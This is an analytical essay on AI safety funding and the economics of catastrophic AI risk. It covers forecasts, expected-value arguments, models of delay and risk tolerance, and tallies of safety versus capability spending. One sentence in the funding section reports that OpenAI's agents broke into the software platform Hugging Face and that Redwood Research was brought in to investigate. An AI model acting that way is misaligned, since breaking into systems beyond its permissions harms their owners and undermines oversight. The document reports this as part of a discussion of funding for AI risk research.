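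Nobody can estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI by counting past cases, because no past case resembles it. Calculating the probability would require a reliable theory, such as the one astronomers have for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts depends on an asteroid's size. No such theory exists for AI. The remaining method is judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously.

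In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The highest quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. In the government's example, research would save an expected 240,000 lives at the experts' median and about 30,000 at the superforecasters', so the decision depends on which group's forecast the government uses.

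A good track record can't settle which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, but such events almost never happen, so the error barely affects the score. Being reasonably sure which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

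They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their main concern, however, is political. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that a guess isn't good enough. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development but still adopt policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible.

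The best reply is that a government can't avoid relying on some view of the risk. In the example, research beats health care if the average risk is above 1.25%, so a government that chooses health care is acting as if the risk is lower, even if it never writes down a number. It doesn't need a precise estimate, but it does need to decide whether the risk is above 1.25%.

A commenter on AI Snake Oil, the site's earlier name, argued that if forecasts of AI risk are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase the risk. The commenter agreed that policies should be worth having if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worth having if it is high.

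Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against policies that impose heavy burdens on people who reject the estimates. It is much weaker against spending on research, since governments regularly fund research on the basis of informed guesses. Much safety research would also pass their own test. Finding out why an AI assistant misleads its users, for example, would be useful even if there were no chance of extinction.

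### Pascal's mugging

A related objection is that expected value lets a tiny probability of an enormous loss override everything else. In a thought experiment devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky and adapted by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a vast reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however small the chance that he is telling the truth.

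Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments about AI. Some people count all the human lives that might ever exist, so for them any chance of extinction outweighs every other problem.

The usual reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260. The stakes needn't be astronomical either, because the government's calculation counted only people now alive.

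This reply is right about the size of the risk, but the chance that a particular payment will prevent the catastrophe is much smaller. At the average risk of 1.36%, the billion-dollar programme has about a one in 74,000 chance of preventing it, and a $1,000 donation to the programme has about a one in 74 billion chance. The donor's chance is tiny only because the donor pays a tiny share of the cost, like someone whose taxes pay for a few bricks in a flood wall. This makes the donation different from Pascal's mugging, despite the long odds. If enough people paid, they would get the whole wall, whereas the mugger would probably still be lying however many people paid him.

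The objection succeeds against someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion but wants to fund research anyway because trillions of people might live in the future. A funder can avoid the objection by checking whether the case for funding still holds when it counts only people alive today and uses probabilities supported by some evidence.

### What caution costs

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who approves new drugs slowly protects patients from dangerous ones, but other patients die while they wait for drugs that work. The principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments still consider the downsides of the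 precautions.

The usual case for preparing early for AI, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, is that if AI arrives late, some money will have been spent early, but if it arrives soon, being unprepared could do severe harm. They question whether the risks are so lopsided, because badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, concentrate power among a few developers and hold back the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. Supporters can also use the argument to justify almost any amount of spending, since they can always point to a possible catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as government staff who understand the technology, better tests and safety research.

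In a 2024 model, the economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. In the model, which he summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone.

The answer depends on how much people value extra income when they are already rich. A standard formula gives the well-being from consumption *c* as

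u(c) = constant + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where γ measures aversion to risk. When γ is 1, the formula becomes logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. All the growth after the first doubling, however long it lasts, then adds no more than that doubling did. Jones's example is that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People with most of what they want would rather have more years in which to enjoy it.

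People in the model accept a 33% chance of extinction if their utility is logarithmic, but only 2% or less if their risk aversion (γ) is 2 or 3. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a different model. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

The result changes again if AI also saves lives. When AI halves death rates, people in Jones's model accept a risk of about 25% even with γ at 3. They are exchanging one risk of death for another, so the low value they place on extra income matters much less. Jones treats a death from AI as equivalent to a death from cancer. Many people would disagree, because cancer leaves other people alive to have children and continue what the dead cared about. Anyone who values future generations should accept less risk than the people in Jones's model do.

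Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether a 10% risk is acceptable. Both could still support research to reduce it, since even someone willing to accept a 33% risk would prefer 32% if the reduction cost little and left the benefits intact. Jones himself has since argued for spending far more on reducing the risk.

### The danger of delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a more direct case against delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

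His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance of failure. The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

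Waiting might make the launch safer, so a limit of 97% doesn't mean people should launch at a risk of 96%. When Bostrom accounts for this, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The best delay is short when safety research advances very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. He generally recommends moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before using it fully, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

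The model seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, which means 2.5% die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If the chance of failure is now 20%, waiting is worthwhile in the model only while research removes more than about 10% of the remaining risk each year. With the actual death rate, research would need to remove only about 3% a year.

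Bostrom also counts only people who are alive today. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that a final judgment would have to include other important factors. The most obvious is future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but very little from a delay of a few years. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

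A case for speed can also appeal to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation is risky if dangerous technology already exists, though most models of the trade-off treat it as perfectly safe. If nuclear weapons and other current dangers create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over a thousand years of stagnation is 63%. If technological progress instead makes the world safe after 50 years, the chance is 5%. Richer societies are also willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

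This gives Cowen's argument the support it lacked, but only as a case for faster technological progress in general. The earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), assumes acceleration is neutral between sectors, which a race to build AI is not. Faster progress in AI without faster progress in safety could increase total risk. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also doubted that wealth would make societies careful, because fear of being conquered can drive even rich countries to build dangerous weapons.

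The argument also depends on what kind of risk AI creates. Some risk accumulates over time, like the risk from keeping nuclear weapons, and moving through the dangerous period faster reduces it. Other risk comes from each new step, such as training a model more powerful than any before it. Changing the pace doesn't reduce that risk by itself, because people take the same steps in the end. Going slower reduces it only if they use the time to learn how to take the next step safely.

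### Research compared with a halt

Suppose Bostrom is right that a successful superintelligence would soon prevent nearly all deaths. A one-year halt would then mean about 62 million more deaths, so it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. The government's research programme means 100,000 more deaths, so it needs to lower the risk by only 0.00125 percentage points. The halt therefore has to reduce the risk by about 600 times as much as the programme, or about 60 times as much if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths.

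A year-long halt to AI development might be worthwhile, but that depends heavily on how large the risk is. If the risk is 10%, the halt is worthwhile as long as it removes about 7% of that risk. At 1%, it has to remove more than three quarters of the risk. At 0.1%, it isn't worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe. These figures leave out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for a halt, and the difficulty of getting rival companies and countries to comply, which would weaken it.

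Someone who takes the 10% estimate seriously therefore has a reasonable case for a pause, provided that researchers can use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), shows how much the case depends on that condition. In his scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the danger below about 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year.

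Without protection, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months allowed for development, even if it used all of the company's computing power. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator who promised to meet both today would be guessing that it is possible.

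Funding research doesn't require any such promise, so even opponents of restrictions, such as Cowen, can support it. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release is a slightly stronger form of caution, and its cost is also modest. Sarma and colleagues think governments should plan this testing as if dangerous abilities will arrive early, because being surprised by one would be far worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

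## How much is spent on safety and on capabilities

The third premise is that safety research gets far less money than capability research. Nobody publishes an official total for either. AI companies don't disclose what they spend on safety, some grantmakers keep part of their giving private, and government agencies that pay for safety research often pay for other things too. Anyone who wants a total has to piece it together from grant databases, job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles.

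Some people estimate that capability spending is about 30 times safety spending, and others estimate about 10,000 times. Most of the difference comes from what they count.

### What to count

A company that counts reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar training as safety work can claim a large safety budget. A stricter count would leave out most of this training because it mainly makes a model pleasant and useful. Outsiders can't see which training a company counts as safety work, and the company may not separate safety spending from capabilities spending at all.

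Whole organisations can be hard to classify as safety or capabilities. In spring 2026 a contractor spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The resulting *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) gives as one example Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has raised $3 billion in two years and has about 50 employees, but its entire public output seems to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. If the $3 billion counts as safety spending, it is more than five times what the main charitable funders gave in 2025. But it could instead count as capability spending, because the company wants to build a superintelligence.

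Policy and advocacy raise a similar question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with 34 employees, probably spends more than $20 million a year. Its work may well reduce the risk from AI, but it isn't research. The contractor also found a project that collects accounts of "AI psychosis" and another that offers Buddhist insights to AI developers. Some organisations work on AI only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk and the rest to subjects such as climate and global health.

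The totals below include policy, training and advocacy, because funders rarely separate them from research. The totals therefore overstate spending on safety research itself.

A strict count of capabilities spending would cover the people who try to make models more capable and the computers they use. Companies seldom publish that figure, so people usually quote reported capital spending instead, which also includes data centres used for answering customers' questions, storing their files and selling advertising. Excluding data centres entirely would also be wrong, because developers need them to train bigger models.

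### Charitable funding

Early spending on AI safety was small. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the field spent about $9 million in 2017. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put annual spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million.

The most detailed recent account is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public. The bulletin covers 13 funders and draws on grant databases, public statements, job postings and some guesswork.

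| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
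| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Both totals count some money twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates Western giving to AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, so the 2025 total is near the top of that range.

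The 2025 total is fairly reliable, because nearly three quarters of it comes from Coefficient's published lists of grants. The 2026 total is mostly planned spending. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation for catastrophic risks, some of which may not involve AI. In the autumn, its public lists showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Those lists leave out some large grants, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, so the true figure is higher, but probably well short of $1 billion.

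The $1 billion may also be too high. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. About half of that is allocated to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare, so AI safety will get less than the table shows unless Coefficient pays out some of its allocations later.

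The figures for the next two funders are even less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. If Coefficient gave $600 million, the OpenAI Foundation $130 million and Longview $100 million, the 2026 total would be about $1.2 billion, still more than twice the 2025 figure.

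Much of this money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient's funds. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a fund that started this year. If the couple stopped funding AI safety, the field would lose most of its current charitable income.

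### Inside the AI companies

AI companies also pay for safety research, but they don't disclose how much they spend on it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried in March to find out how many people work on it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI gave her no figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work it out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources.

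According to the column reprinted in Mint, Glass.ai found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies, or about 3.4%, worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373, almost a third.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all protested that the numbers were too low, but none offered a better one, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said it builds safety into all its key teams instead of keeping it in one department, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

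The companies are probably right that Glass.ai missed people, because its method can't find someone who works on safety under a vague job title and has no public profile. But Glass.ai also included temporary research fellows, participants in bug bounties (which pay outsiders for finding flaws), and staff who keep products secure or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Many of these people would fall outside a definition limited to catastrophic risk. Only the companies have the records to show whether Glass.ai missed more people than it wrongly included.

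Headcount is also a poor measure of results. Olson points out that a core team of about a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. A small safety team could be equally productive. However, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* concludes that xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek basically don't have a safety team.

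To compare this work with charitable funding, we have to assume a cost per person. If each of Glass.ai's 373 people costs $600,000 a year, including office space and some computing power, the total is about $220 million. At $2 million each, which would allow for more expensive experiments, it is about $750 million. These figures suggest that the four companies together spend about as much on safety as charitable funders did in 2025, within a factor of two or three.

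Computing power matters as much as staff, because researchers need to run experiments on large models to test many of their ideas. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

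The promise was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the promise, to be used over four years. If the company's total over those four years turned out to be ten times what it had already secured, the team's full share would have been 2% of that total.

### Governments and universities

Britain is the largest known government funder of AI safety testing. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $90 million), according to Mint. The £240 million is more than three and a half times that budget, so it presumably covers several years. The equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year.

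In June, two members of the US House of Representatives published a draft bill that would raise CAISI's budget to $100 million a year. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill may fail because House Democrats have signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders are reportedly sceptical.

The imbalance is smaller when these budgets are compared with what governments spend on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that British public bodies committed about $454 million to AI contracts in 2024. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is about a fifth of that. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year on average, and CAISI's budget is less than 1% of that annual average. Relative to what each spends on AI, the British government therefore seems to take testing much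 more seriously than the American government does.

University research is the hardest part to estimate. A professor who studies why image-recognition systems fail on unusual photographs may be doing safety research or just trying to make better software. In 2023, universities may have contributed anywhere from about $220,000 to $64 million, excluding work funded by safety-minded donors. The low figure includes only academics with links to effective altruism, and the high figure adds a share of related work by other academics.

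Some university money already appears under another heading. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 academic safety projects in 2025, and Manifund counts that as philanthropy. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. It could be listed under government, charity or industry, so adding up the three categories risks counting it three times.

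Counting papers avoids the problem of prices but still requires a definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety. That is close to the 3.4% of staff that Glass.ai found working on safety two years later, although papers and staff are different measures and the two counts cover partly different people.

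### How many people work on safety

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and it cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100. It says the 2025 figure may be too low because the analysis included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that there are a few thousand, not all of whom work on the risk of AI systems seeking power. For comparison, one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

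Counts like these can also be too high. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS kept finding the same names in senior positions at several organisations, in one case at four. Many of these people had funded the organisations and then joined as advisers or leaders. The contractor also found many websites, apparently set up in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned, that gave a statement about the importance of the problem and a contact address. Adding up the names on every staff page would therefore count some people several times and include inactive projects.

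### Safety money in China

Almost all of the charitable money described so far comes from Western donors. According to ChinaTalk, independent AI safety work in China has basically no money. A Chinese graduate who wants to do this work full time can look for a poorly funded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs.

China has enough rich people to pay for more safety work. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion together. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support causes the government approves of, such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave most of the American total.

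Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under another law from 2016, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits used to get 80% to 90% of their money from abroad. In the years after the law, they came to get about that share from domestic sources instead.

The Chinese state funds safety research through institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both also build AI models, and safety competes with their other work for money. The Shanghai lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about one in ten of the papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is a network of people employed by other institutions, and it has no staff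 or budget of its own. Chinese spending on safety therefore can't be worked out from a list of grants or agency budgets.

### From 1 to 30 up to 1 to 10,000

The Western figures can still be put together, with very different levels of confidence.

| Source | Amount per year | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable funders | $566 million | 2025 | Sum of Manifund's figures |
| Charitable funders | $1.2 to $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | Manifund's figures, with a lower version in case plans fall short |
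| Four AI companies | $220 to $750 million | March 2026 | Glass.ai's 373 staff at $600,000 to $2 million each |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2026 | Annual budget |
| US CAISI | $10 million | 2026 | Annual budget |
| Universities | no usable total | | |

This comes to between about $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion for 2026. This total leaves out universities, other governments, and the companies Glass.ai didn't examine.

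On the capability side, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. Stanford HAI puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025. This investment shouldn't be added to the capital spending, because AI start-ups spend much of what they raise on renting computers from companies like these four.

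The ratio depends on which figures one picks.

| Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 373 safety staff at four companies | their 10,600 or so other staff | 1 to 28 |
| $1.6 to $2.7 billion from all sources, 2026 | $725 billion of capital spending, 2026 | between 1 to 270 and 1 to 470 |
| $566 million from charitable funders, 2025 | $285.9 billion of private investment, 2025 | 1 to 505 |
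| $50 million, Ord's upper figure for 2020 | $410 billion of capital spending, 2025 | 1 to 8,200 |

The last row is unfair, because it compares an old figure for safety with a recent one for capabilities. Ord's range includes safety figures below $41 million, and any of those would make the ratio more extreme than 1 to 10,000. A strict definition of safety work can give a similar ratio with current figures. Someone who thinks that only about 70 researchers in the world are doing useful work on controlling superintelligence, and who allows $1 million for each, gets about 1 to 10,000 against this year's capital spending.

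The first row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it compares staff at the same companies, but it counts lawyers, salespeople and cooks as capability staff. If only half of the non-safety staff do capability research, the ratio is 1 to 14. If the companies also have three times as many safety staff as Glass.ai found, it is about 1 to 4. Measured in money, the gap would probably be larger, because capability researchers train the biggest models and so use far more computing power per person.

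Safety gets less than capabilities on every one of these counts, so the premise holds, but the size of the gap is uncertain. While the companies keep their figures private, we can't rule out a ratio of 1 to 4 in research staff, which would surprise most people who repeat the argument. The ratios in the hundreds are arithmetically correct, but they mostly compare spending on safety researchers with spending on buildings and chips. We can't infer from any of these ratios what the ratio should be.

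The gap may also be narrowing in relative terms, though in dollars it is still growing by hundreds of billions a year. Capital spending at the four companies was about 720 times charitable funding for AI safety in 2025, and it will be about 390 times in 2026 if both sides meet their plans. To keep pace with the 77% rise in capital spending, charitable funding has to reach only about $1 billion this year, and it probably will.

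Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, considers the field well funded and published a map of nearly $3 billion in funding in October 2026. She has a point relative to the field's own past, since donors may give more than a hundred times as much this year as the whole field spent in 2017. However, totals of this size can cover many years. For example, the $3.5 billion of AI safety funding recorded in Manifund's database, Trace, includes grants going back to 2007. The four technology companies' planned capital spending this year amounts to more than $3.5 billion every two days.

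### New money from AI fortunes

Far more charitable money may become available, mostly from the AI industry. Nan Ransohoff, a writer who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion in assets meant for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion a year.

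Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, used her model when Smith asked him what would happen if both companies listed their shares. He put the new giving at "$40-ish billion" a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers every cause, from malaria to museums, not just AI safety. Berger noted that it would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

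But if the new donors gave even 5% of $37 billion a year to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion, as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Berger avoided predicting how much of the money would reach Coefficient, since Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves.

Neither company had gone public when the interview appeared in September. Anthropic has since done so, which makes its shares easier to sell but doesn't require anyone to donate the proceeds.

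TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink too, perhaps just when people have new reasons to want them checked. Ransohoff thinks giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations double and donors pay out a larger share. If valuations halved and donors still gave 10%, her figure of $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion. A crash would presumably also slow capability spending, so the ratio of safety to capability spending might not change much. But the models already released would still be in use, and fewer people would be studying them.

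Donors can partly protect themselves by selling AI shares early and investing the money elsewhere, but that wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Redwood Research is one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate when its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. Last November, Redwood received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, funded mainly by a Facebook fortune. If the next such grant comes from people who own shares in Anthropic, the recipient may hesitate to publish something that would hurt Anthropic, or may be suspected of hesitating.

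Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient said in October that, by default, it keeps no stake in the AI companies it invests in and donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its work on AI policy doesn't depend on what those companies are worth. That rule doesn't cover shares held by the people who may soon be giving Coefficient money.

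## Whether more money for safety research would help

Safety research is underfunded only if the next dollar spent on it would do more good than the same dollar spent on something else. Its small share of spending doesn't by itself show this. A town might spend a thousand times as much on building houses as on smoke alarms. Doubling the alarm budget would save almost nobody if every bedroom already had a working alarm, but it might save many people if half the bedrooms had none.

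### How fast returns fall

Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so each extra dollar usually buys less than the one before. A simple way to describe this is a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of spending buys the same reduction in risk:

R(S) = R₀ − k · log₂(S / S₀)

Here R is the risk of catastrophe, S is spending, R₀ and S₀ are their present values, and k is the reduction in risk from each doubling of spending. The next dollar lowers the risk by k / (S · ln 2), so at ten times the spending, a dollar lowers the risk by a tenth as much.

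Suppose each doubling of spending on safety research removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 8 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, and health care saves 100,000 lives for every $1 billion, as in the government's choice described earlier. Safety research is then the better use of money until spending on it reaches about $115 billion, over 40 times this year's total. If each doubling removes only 0.001 percentage points, that threshold falls to about $1.2 billion, which is less than the field already gets.

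Capability spending doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if it raises the risk or changes how much a doubling of safety research achieves. Showing that safety is underfunded therefore requires an estimate of k, which the ratio of safety to capability spending doesn't provide.

Nobody has shown that safety research follows this curve. Returns may rise at first, because a researcher with good colleagues usually gets more done than one working alone. The curve also can't continue forever, since enough doublings would push the risk below zero. But returns probably diminish in some way, so the field could have been badly underfunded in 2017 without being underfunded now.

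### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He used his 2024 model to study whether they should take the risk at all.

He starts with the value that American government agencies put on a life, about $10 million, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

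If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than America's annual GDP per person, about $85,000, but it protects the rest of someone's life, so people can spread the cost over many years. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Jones compares this with Covid. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by staying home and working less, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

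The Covid comparison supports a smaller figure than the value-of-life calculation. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If that had removed a 0.3% risk of death, people would have paid about $1.1 million for each life saved, a ninth of the official value. At that price, removing a 1% risk from AI would be worth about 13% of one year's GDP, or less than 0.7% a year over two decades.

Both calculations give the value of removing the risk completely. Real spending might remove only part of it, so Jones adds a model of how well spending works. His formula for the remaining risk is equivalent to

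risk = (1 − φ)·δ + φ·δ·(1 − ξ)ⁿ

where δ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. Total spending, n, is measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one whole year of GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending an entire year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

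With these inputs, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In 10 million simulations with different inputs, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified 65% of the time, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than a hundred times what the whole field gets.

### What the calculation assumes about effectiveness

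The best amount to spend was zero in 33% of Jones's simulations, mainly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If spending a year's GDP would remove 10% of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount in the model is zero. No study has measured this share. Jones gave every value from 0 to 99% equal probability, so the 65% reflects the ranges he chose and isn't the probability that heavy spending is right. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact amount to spend.

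The recommendations also seem too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at current GDP. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model calculates the benefit of ten years of spending but seems to count the cost of only one, which probably explains the discrepancy.

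If we count the full cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was higher than the baseline, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety.

His pessimistic assumption about the first few billion dollars matters just as much. In the baseline, $1 billion removes only about 1/84,000 of the risk, while the government's programme in the earlier example removed 1/1,000. A small field with many untried ideas could plausibly do much better, but there is little evidence of how much better.

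The simpler part of his argument still gives a useful test. If the American government values the lives of about 340 million people in the United States at $10 million each, it should be willing to spend $1 billion on anything that lowers the risk by about one in 3.4 million. A donor who could otherwise save a life for $10,000 through health care should require a larger reduction. Counting everyone in the world, $1 billion would have to lower the risk by one in 80,000 to do as much good as health care. A research programme could therefore be worth funding with tax money even if a charity would do more good by spending on health care.

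### Gan's model of a laboratory

A company can give safety research computing power as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how an AI company should divide its computing power in the 18-month scenario from Gan's work on risk ceilings. At the start, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

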